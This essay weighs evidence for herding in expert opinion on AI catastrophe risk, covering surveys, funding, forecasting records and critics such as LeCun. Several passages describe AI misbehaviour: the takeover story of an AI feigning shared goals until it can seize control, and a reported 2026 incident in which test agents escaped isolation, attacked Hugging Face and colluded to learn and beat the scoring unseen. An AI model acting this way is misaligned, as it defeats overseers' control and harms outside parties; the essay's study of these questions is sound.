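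Choi and Kim surveyed 108 employees from 30 business teams that had recently faced a crisis, and asked about six of Janis's eight symptoms. The symptoms fell into two clusters:

| Symptoms | Correlation with flawed decision-making | Correlation with the team's reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, explaining away warnings | 0.44 | −0.19 (not significant) |
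| Feeling invulnerable, morally right and unanimous | −0.41 | 0.47 |

If these results are right, unanimity and confidence are poor warning signs, and pressure on dissenters is a better one. But Choi and Kim found the two clusters only after seeing the data, and they warn that the results are tentative. Also, the employees described their teams after the crisis, so those whose team had done well may have remembered it as more united than it was.

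Other evidence for the theory is weak. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) cites a 1990 review in which most studies had found only partial support. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) describes an experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held up, and seven showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron argued that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis had supposed (reported in Rose, 2011, *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*). If Baron is right, we learn little from finding its symptoms in a particular group.

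Aldag complains that many people now use the word "groupthink" for anything a group does before a bad outcome. Every group failure then counts as groupthink by definition. Janis himself set a much higher standard. He wrote in 1989 that an investigator had to find nearly all of the symptoms, along with their supposed causes and the defects that were supposed to follow.

### How far a sign should move belief

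A warning sign's likelihood ratio is the share of herded consensuses in which it appears divided by the share of sound ones in which it appears. If a sign appeared in 80% of herded consensuses and 60% of sound ones (invented figures), its likelihood ratio would be 80/60, or 1.33.

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a consensus is herded has odds of 1 to 9. Finding the sign multiplies the odds by 1.33 and raises the probability to about 13%. Three such signs, if independent, multiply the odds by about 2.37 and raise the probability to about 21%. A critic who finds three warning signs, each present in most herded consensuses, should therefore still think that this consensus is probably sound.

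Not finding the sign would be more informative than finding it. The sign is missing from 20% of herded consensuses and 40% of sound ones, so its absence halves the odds of herding and lowers the probability to about 5%.

Warning signs are rarely independent, because one cause can produce several of them. If senior officials dislike dissent, critics' careers will suffer and summaries will tend to omit their objections. If three signs always occur together, finding all three raises the probability only to 13%, the same as finding one, and multiplying their three ratios would count the same evidence three times.

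Looking mainly at failures can make a weak warning sign seem strong. Suppose a sign is present in 80% of herded consensuses and 60% of sound ones. Investigators examine the herded ones thoroughly and find every case, but notice the sign in only a third of the sound ones that have it. They will therefore find it in 80% of herded consensuses and 20% of sound ones, and conclude that its likelihood ratio is 4. At that ratio, one sign would raise the estimated probability of herding from 10% to 31%, and three such signs would raise it to 88%.

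A warning sign can be valuable even if most herded consensuses lack it. If a sign appeared in 40% of herded consensuses but only 5% of sound ones, its likelihood ratio would be 8, and finding it would raise the estimated probability of herding from 10% to 47%.

To replace these invented figures with real ones, researchers would have to choose consensuses without regard to how they turned out, and have people who didn't know the outcomes look for the warning signs. They would also need separate evidence of which consensuses were herded. Even the first step is hard. Jervis writes in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* that it would be difficult to determine how often intelligence agencies are right or wrong.

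### Signs that probably discriminate better

Until someone measures the signs, we can at least ask which would be rare among people who weigh evidence properly. The clearest example is treating contrary evidence as confirmation. Suppose analysts think there is an 80% chance that a country has hidden weapons, and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding them if they exist. In 100 such countries, 80 would have weapons, and the inspectors would find them in 40. Of the 60 countries where they found nothing, 40 would have weapons. So a search that finds nothing should lower the probability from 80% to 67%.

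An analyst can reasonably remain fairly confident after a fruitless search, but not become more confident because of it, unless the inspectors also found something suspicious, such as signs of a cover-up. Growing confidence after a fruitless search is therefore a valuable warning sign, though it appears in only two of the eight cases.

If experts do not say what evidence would change their minds, that is also a plausible warning sign, since anyone who is following the evidence should be able to name some. Jervis points out that intelligence analysts often do not realize that nothing could disprove their beliefs in time. In 1978 they assumed that the Shah of Iran would crack down on protesters if the unrest became serious. When he did not, they concluded that he was still in control. He fled the country in January 1979. However, experts can easily name a test, and doing so proves little unless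 they accept the result.

A reader with both a full report and its summary can check whether the summary omits a dissent. Every summary omits something, so the importance of an omitted dissent depends on who disagreed and whether the objection would have changed the conclusion. The Energy Department's dissent over the tubes was important on both counts.

Reliance on a few sources is more worrying among specialists than among the people who endorse their conclusions. The doctors who signed the Durban Declaration could trust specialists who had several independent kinds of evidence, but the specialists in the muscle disease that Greenberg studied kept citing the same laboratory.

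Penalties for dissent are harder to interpret, despite Choi and Kim's results, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a dissenter was punished for an unwelcome conclusion or a bad argument. *Skeptic* suggests asking whether a study would have been published if it had found the opposite. But leading journals published critics in several of these cases, whether or not the critics were right. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published George Mann's attack on the dietary-fat theory, and *Nature* published Fisher's doubts that smoking causes lung cancer.

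## Whether concern about AI risk shows the signs

People who worry about AI risk make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so preventing it deserves serious effort. The other is that the catastrophe has a particular probability, such as 10%. AI researchers broadly agree on the first claim, but their estimates of the probability range from almost zero to near certainty.

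The answer also depends on whose agreement we examine. Tens of thousands of people do AI research. A much smaller group, the AI safety community, works on preventing AI catastrophes, mostly in nonprofits, universities and special teams at AI companies. Herding could be common in the safety community but rare among AI researchers as a whole.

### What AI researchers agree on

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. The group asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

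| Survey | Researchers | Median chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | Year by which such machines are as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 and 2022 risk figures come from a slightly different question, about whether AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

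The answers behind these medians varied widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the 2024 answers ran from 1% to 25%. There is more agreement about what to do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported "broad agreement" in the 2023 survey that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, though respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

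Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The specialists gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions, and five risks stayed above 10% even with practical precautions. However, $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. The list also included environmental harm and unemployment, so the survey provides little information about the risk of extinction.

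MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the figures for the 18 risks because the categories overlap. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. The experts also specialized in AI risk, and people rarely choose that specialty if they think the risks are trivial.

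The experts answered anonymously, which removes most of the motive for reputational herding. They read one another's reasoning between rounds, so their final answers weren't independent, but they still didn't converge on one fear. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, when each expert named three top concerns, the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

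In July 2026 more than 1,250 AI researchers and executives, many of them from the leading companies, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* says they are begging the American government to slow AI down, but the passage it quotes says only that the world "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to do so. People with very different estimates of the probability of disaster could all sign that statement.

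### How wording and funding may affect the surveys

Critics say that AI Impacts' questions invite alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines better than people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Critics also object that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity.

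Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers think extinction is a real concern. She also pointed out that she had written a detailed case against the argument that AI will cause extinction. AI Impacts adds in its methods *FAQ* that it used four questions about such outcomes and put two to each respondent. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three questions and 10% for the fourth.

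This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result. But all four questions mention extinction, so someone who had never worried about it still had to pick a number. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *What are AI researchers worried about?* by asking thousands of AI researchers an open question in mid-2024 about what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or a comparable disaster, while 11% named malicious use. The surveys don't contradict each other, because someone can think extinction is 10% likely in the long run and still worry more about misinformation this year. But most AI researchers are evidently not preoccupied with extinction.

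Wording affects other answers. In 2024, researchers thought that machines would probably outdo people at every *task* by 2042, but wouldn't be able to take over every *occupation* until 2098. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the surveyors can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

The people who replied may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in 2024, and about 10% of the recipients answered. Of those who answered the questions on extinction, 51% gave it at least a 10% chance. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to give it that chance, the share among everyone contacted would be about 28%. The survey could also understate concern, since the surveyors think they reached too few people at the leading AI companies, where some of the most worried researchers work.

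Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among researchers in the 2023 survey. Grace's funders are a less convincing source of bias, because they supported the people who wrote the questions but had no power over most respondents.

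### The signs, one by one

The table applies the seven warning signs from the historical cases. It adds two that critics of AI safety often mention, concentrated funding and overlapping social circles.

| Sign | AI researchers as a whole | AI safety community |
|---|---|---|
| Many statements, few sources | Not measurable | Present |
| Dissent or caveats dropped | Absent | Absent |
| Contrary evidence taken as confirmation | Not measurable | Present, in a mild form |
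| Endorsement before a decisive test | Present | Present |
| Career cost to dissent | Not measurable | Not measurable |
| Forecasts too close together | Absent | Absent |
| No finding that would change minds | Not measurable | Not measurable |
| Concentrated funding | Absent | Present |
| Overlapping social circles | Not measurable | Present |

Early endorsement appeared in all eight historical cases, so it doesn't help here either. Building an AI much smarter than people would be the decisive test.

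Experts have mostly continued to state their caveats. The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts produced in February 2026, calls the future course of AI "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, but that the risk from present models was low.

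Estimates vary widely even among people who work on safety. In SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of extinction at about one half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. If experts were copying one another's numbers, their estimates should be closer together than this. But a wide spread doesn't show that each expert has weighed the evidence, since guesses also vary. Dietterich doubts that most survey respondents carry out a careful risk analysis.

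At least one prominent expert adjusts his public estimate toward other people's. Geoffrey Hinton has said that he puts the risk above 50% but usually gives 10 to 20% in public because others he respects think it is lower. This adjustment may make his public figure more accurate, but anyone who averages that figure with his colleagues' estimates is counting the colleagues' views twice.

### How many arguments lie behind the warnings

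In the most common account of how AI could destroy humanity, people build an AI that is very good at achieving goals, but its goals differ from theirs because nobody knows how to specify or check an AI's goals reliably. The AI then takes control, because control is useful for almost any goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed much of this argument before 2015, when no AI existed that could test it.

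*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Nine thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments of this kind, chiefly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Four thought too many people adopted the views of a few leaders. One of the 17, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". The interviewees were not a representative sample, and the interviewer asked them to name their field's mistakes, so some criticism was to be expected. Still, these insiders described the pattern Greenberg found in research on muscle disease, where hundreds of papers led back to a few.

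Other arguments don't depend on the takeover story. Some of the 17 were more concerned about people misusing AI, or about a gradual loss of human influence as companies and governments hand over decisions. In 2024 Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Several of the ten could fail without affecting the others. The last is that experts believe in the risk, which adds little evidence if the other nine arguments persuaded those experts.

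The general claim that AI could be catastrophic therefore has several supports, while the forecast of a takeover has few. Nobody asked the thousands of surveyed researchers to explain their estimates, so it is unknown how far they rely on either.

### Funding, friendships and dissent

The largest charitable funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its share of all spending on AI safety is hard to calculate because AI companies employ many safety researchers and don't publish what they cost. But a nonprofit that wants to study AI catastrophe has few other places to apply for money, much as early AI researchers depended on ARPA. AI research as a whole gets most of its money from companies that want to sell AI, and from governments. These funders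 have little reason to reward people for predicting extinction, though some critics suspect that such predictions make the products sound impressive.

Members of the safety community also know one another well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with three alarmed statements from the autumn of 2026. Two are by Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Christiano and Cotra are married. As with Wegman's map of climate scientists, this shows that they talk, but not that either has copied the other. Still, a reader shouldn't treat their agreement as if two strangers had reached the same conclusion.

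Concern about AI isn't confined to this circle. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than 20 authors, from universities and policy institutes as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They include Andrew Barto, a pioneer of training AI by reward, and the economist Anton Korinek. Because they wrote the paper jointly, it still counts as only one statement.

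It is harder to judge how much people are penalized for dissent. Richard Ngo, one of the 17 interviewees, complained that the AI safety movement favors people who are worried about AI for jobs and grants. That could silence doubters, but it may also be ordinary hiring for a cause, as when a malaria charity prefers people who think malaria matters. Telling the two apart would require comparing equally qualified applicants with different views. Several interviewees criticized the movement's leaders under their own names, so moderate dissent can't be very dangerous. But all 17 took the risk from AI seriously to some degree, so their experience can't show what happens to people who reject it altogether.

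Some of the pressure inside AI companies has been against expressing alarm. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that executives tried "to sound sensible" in the press but expressed fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Employees may also have signed contracts that limit what they can say about their employer.

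### Whether anything would change believers' minds

In many versions of the takeover story, the AI pretends to share its makers' goals until it is strong enough to resist them. A safe AI and a dangerous one would then both behave well in tests, so people who believe the story can reasonably treat good behavior as weak evidence of safety. If they treated it as evidence of danger, they would be repeating the mistake about Iraq's weapons.

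Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closer to that mistake when they discuss experts who disagree with them. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that such disagreement is to be expected in an immature field, which they believe this one is. They think it dangerous for an immature field to build such powerful machines. They also cite the many scientists who share their fears. But if agreement among experts would make their thesis more likely, disagreement must make it at least a little less likely. They do concede that disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, and they advise readers to judge the arguments directly.

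Believers do revise their forecasts of when AI will reach particular milestones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who published a scenario in 2025 in which AI began improving itself very rapidly in 2027, subsequently changed his expected date to a later one. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that it seemed to be 2027 "after all". It is less clear what would persuade him or others that such an AI would be safe. Alex Turner, another of the 17 interviewees, complained that people who relied on the older arguments were not looking for ways to test them. A 10% forecast is also harder to refute than Ehrlich's predictions of famine by specific dates, because it gives a 90% chance that the event won't happen.

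### Whether opinions moved with events or with prominent people

If AI researchers were following famous colleagues, their estimates of the risk should have risen in 2023. That March, thousands of people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and hundreds of AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

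AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers before and after these events, in 2022 and October 2023, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that the questions were nearly identical. The median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%, while the date by which researchers expected machines to outdo people at every task moved 12 years earlier. ChatGPT had come out between the surveys, so researchers apparently responded much more to what they could see AI doing than to the warnings. The two surveys reached different people, but they are still the best available evidence against a cascade among AI researchers.

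The median then doubled to 10% by December 2024, which exaggerates the change in opinion. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half say 10% or higher. In 2023, between 38% and 51% had done so, depending on the question. Between the two surveys, AI improved a great deal, but Hinton also won a Nobel Prize and used the attention to repeat his warnings, so it is unclear from the timing which mattered more.

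A similar comparison for 2026 isn't yet possible. That July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September, but its respondents had answered 19 months before the attack. The website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. That is no higher than the 2024 figure of 51%, but Cybernews asked a different question, had no earlier poll to compare with, and polled so few people that its figure could easily be off by ten points.

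Public statements did change, and their timing suggests that Coxon influenced them as much as the incident did. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July and investigators published the details in August, but the burst of warnings came in September, within days of Coxon's resignation. Hubinger and Turner publicly agreed with him, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. By September 10, Christiano was warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

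Coxon may have made it easier for others to say what they already thought, as the first person to speak does in Granovetter's example, without changing anyone's opinion. Hubinger and Turner had worked on the problem for years. The September statements are therefore good evidence that many insiders were worried, but not that they had just learned something new.

### What the 2026 incidents add

In the July incident, OpenAI agents that were being tested on their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could beat it. OpenAI's researchers had not known what the agents were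 doing. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The summary adds that people who feared catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years.

These incidents are separate evidence in an important respect, because a mistake in Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's reasoning could not have caused a break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face also examined the attack, so the facts don't depend only on OpenAI or on nonprofits that already believed in the danger. Something like this was also predictable from the older arguments, according to which an AI pursuing almost any goal may find it useful to escape restrictions.

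The incidents bear on only part of the argument, however. They show that agents can break out of a test, work together and do things nobody authorized, but not that agents want lasting power or could defeat humanity. Someone who regards AI as ordinary, unreliable software might also have expected trouble from hundreds of agents instructed to hack.

Suppose the incidents were twice as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should then raise it to about 18%. A second incident should add less than the first if it happened because companies train and test their agents in similar ways. Another expert's alarm about the same incident should add almost nothing, unless that expert has noticed something the others missed.

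Outsiders have less information for judging a later piece of evidence. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Mother Jones calls this the most influential new evidence behind that autumn's alarm. But Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Most people who cite the report therefore know METR's conclusion but cannot check its evidence, much like people in a cascade. Cotra herself said that the debate most urgently needed more and better "concrete evidence".

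## Whether dismissal of AI risk shows the signs

People who dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe usually claim that it can't happen, that it is too far off to be worth studying, or that worrying about it distracts from more pressing harms. An expert can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

Few experts make the first claim. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, only about a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 1% or lower. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly questions a panel of AI experts who are less worried. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that they put the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026),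 however, reports that the median expert on the same panel saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

The second claim has been more popular. In a survey published in January 2025, 42% of AI experts agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. No recent survey has measured support for the third claim. The economist Tim Harford makes a mild version of it in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), complaining that AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

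Dismissal is probably a minority view by now. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. But their reasons could be unrelated to extinction.

### LeCun's argument and other reasoned doubts

Yann LeCun, the best-known skeptic, bases his view partly on a technical argument. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that if each piece has a chance *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* pieces is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 pieces will be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 pieces almost never. He concludes that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence, which he thinks will take a system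 that learns how the physical world works and predicts the results of its actions.

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, but newer models often check and revise their work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports METR's May 2026 estimate that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. A model could not do this if its errors accumulated as the formula implies.

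LeCun has underestimated language models before. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves, though one right answer doesn't show that they understand the physical world in general.

Yann LeCun repeated his doubts in Seoul in October 2026, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. Those exceptions matter because hacking and much of AI research consist of writing software. He also said that no all-powerful system can suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually in many fields. He argued that with proper safety standards, AI is safer to develop than a jet. But jets became safe because investigators learned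 from crashes, and Yudkowsky doubts that people would survive the first accident with a superhuman AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that governments shouldn't base costly policies on estimates of the risk, because nobody has a tested method for calculating it. They don't argue that the risk is low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes the danger seriously, agrees that there is no standard method. This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know that the risk is 10%, and equally to anyone who claims to know that it is zero.

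In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought the risk from AI was very low and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The skeptics were unusually thorough, spending a median of 80 hours on the project compared with the worried group's 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Yet the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

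Much of the disagreement came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years, with the skeptics putting the chance of severe harm from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

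Other dismissals focus more on the people who worry than on their arguments. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told a French newspaper that superintelligence is "science fiction" and that the young employees who fear it are naive and often not engineers (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He also said that researchers do not share this fear, but AI Impacts' surveys show that many do.

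### Field's survey of what experts know

Severin Field, a researcher on a fellowship in Cambridge, tested whether experts who dismiss the risk have examined the arguments for it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he emailed about 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and said whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

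| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem: making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that is more capable than people | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: AIs with different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% |

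Field's abstract says 21% of the experts had "heard of" instrumental convergence, which makes them look more ignorant than they were, because 37% knew at least a little about it. People can also know an idea without knowing its name, and about half of the experts agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Experts who knew less about safety were less worried. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

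The links were weak, however. The strongest correlation between knowledge of a safety idea and one of the main beliefs was −0.30, so differences in knowledge accounted for about 9% of the differences in belief. Knowledge was almost unrelated to whether experts thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. 77% thought they should be, so at least 19% must have agreed with both this and the claim that human-level AI is too far away to worry about.

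Field's results could also mean that worried people choose to study AI safety. He recruited most of his ten or so safety researchers through his own fellowship program. They would know the terms and be worried, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation. Experts who were already interested may also have been more likely to reply.

Part of the survey could distinguish between these explanations. Field randomly assigned each expert to read one of four short articles, three of which warned about advanced technology. If ignorance causes skepticism, the warnings should have increased concern. They had no clear effect, but only 87 people reached that part of the survey, and a few minutes' reading can't teach someone much about a subject. The institute's skeptics had 80 hours to consider the subject and hardly changed their views either, though the institute had chosen them because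 they disagreed strongly with the other group. Ignorance probably explains some dismissal of AI risk, but not dismissal by the people who have considered it most carefully.

### Verdicts on the nine signs

The table applies the signs to forecasters who have studied the risk and think it low, and to AI researchers who dismiss it.

| Sign | Forecasters who rate the risk low | AI researchers who dismiss it |
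|---|---|---|
| Many statements, few sources | Not measurable | Not measurable |
| Dissent or caveats dropped | Absent | Not measurable |
| Contrary evidence taken as confirmation | Absent | Present, in a mild form |
| Endorsement before a decisive test | Present | Present |
| Career cost to dissent | Not measurable | Not measurable |
| Forecasts too close together | Absent | Not measurable |
| No finding that would change minds | Absent | Not measurable |
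| Concentrated funding | Present | Absent |
| Overlapping social circles | Present | Not measurable |

Six of the nine signs cannot be measured for dismissive researchers, compared with two for the AI safety community. Members of that community have examined their own movement in interviews, but nobody has asked dismissive researchers where they got their views. The fact that fewer signs have been found among dismissive researchers is therefore not evidence that they herd less.

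Skeptics offer several separate arguments, which suggests that their view doesn't come from a single source. But some of their apparent support is counted twice. Harford cites AI programs that put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. Language models learn from what people have written, so their agreement with human forecasters isn't independent evidence.

Many of the skeptics in the 2023 project said they found their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Anyone who cites their 0.12% estimate as a reason not to worry leaves out this concern.

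LeCun blames the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face on badly designed isolation and says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Jordan also blames poor engineering, and expects more such episodes. They have a point about the engineering, but investigators found that the agents had done things nobody authorized. Neither man says the incident makes AI look safer, so neither repeats the mistake officials made about Iraq. Jordan comes closer to it when he calls the companies' warnings "theater". If he takes their silence as a sign that there is nothing to fear and their alarm as a bid for attention, nothing they say can count against his view.

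*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in its experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's forecasts are therefore not close enough together to suggest herding.

The 2023 skeptics also said what would change their minds. One of the best tests they and the worried group found was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The institute last asked its panel about catastrophe in May and June 2026, before the break-in, so those answers can't show whether the incident changed anyone's mind. LeCun wrote in 2024 that people should have a hint of a design for a system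 smarter than a house cat before they urgently work on controlling superhuman AI. That is a condition of sorts, but he didn't say how to tell whether someone has met it.

Open Philanthropy, the main charitable funder of AI safety, paid for the 2023 project. If its money influenced the result, it should have pushed the estimates up. AI researchers' funding isn't concentrated, though most of their funders hope to gain from AI.

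Superforecasters are a small group, and tournaments select them for similar habits, such as starting from how often an event has happened in the past. They could all make the same mistake about something unprecedented without copying one another. In 2023, both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because a peer's change of mind would signal new information, which is how people reason in a cascade.

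### Who has forecast AI progress better

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict events related to AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

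Later forecasts erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Three-quarters of them thought human-level AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction. The table compares some of their median forecasts with one by the institute's expert panel, from *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

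| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on a set of hacking tasks, 2025 | Mostly worried | 62% | 82% |
| AI's score on a set of software repairs, 2025 | Mostly worried | 88% | 81% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Mostly worried | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, 2025 | Mostly worried | 2% | 0.6% |
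| AI's score on hard programming problems, 2026 | Expert panel | 14% | At least 33% |

Forecasts about software repairs and public concern should have been more cautious. The result on hard programming problems is also less impressive than it looks. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that there were only 15 problems. The new model solved five, but earlier models had already solved three between them, so it added only two. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists.

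Cautious forecasts also did well outside AI. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected machines to remove 0.3 to 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

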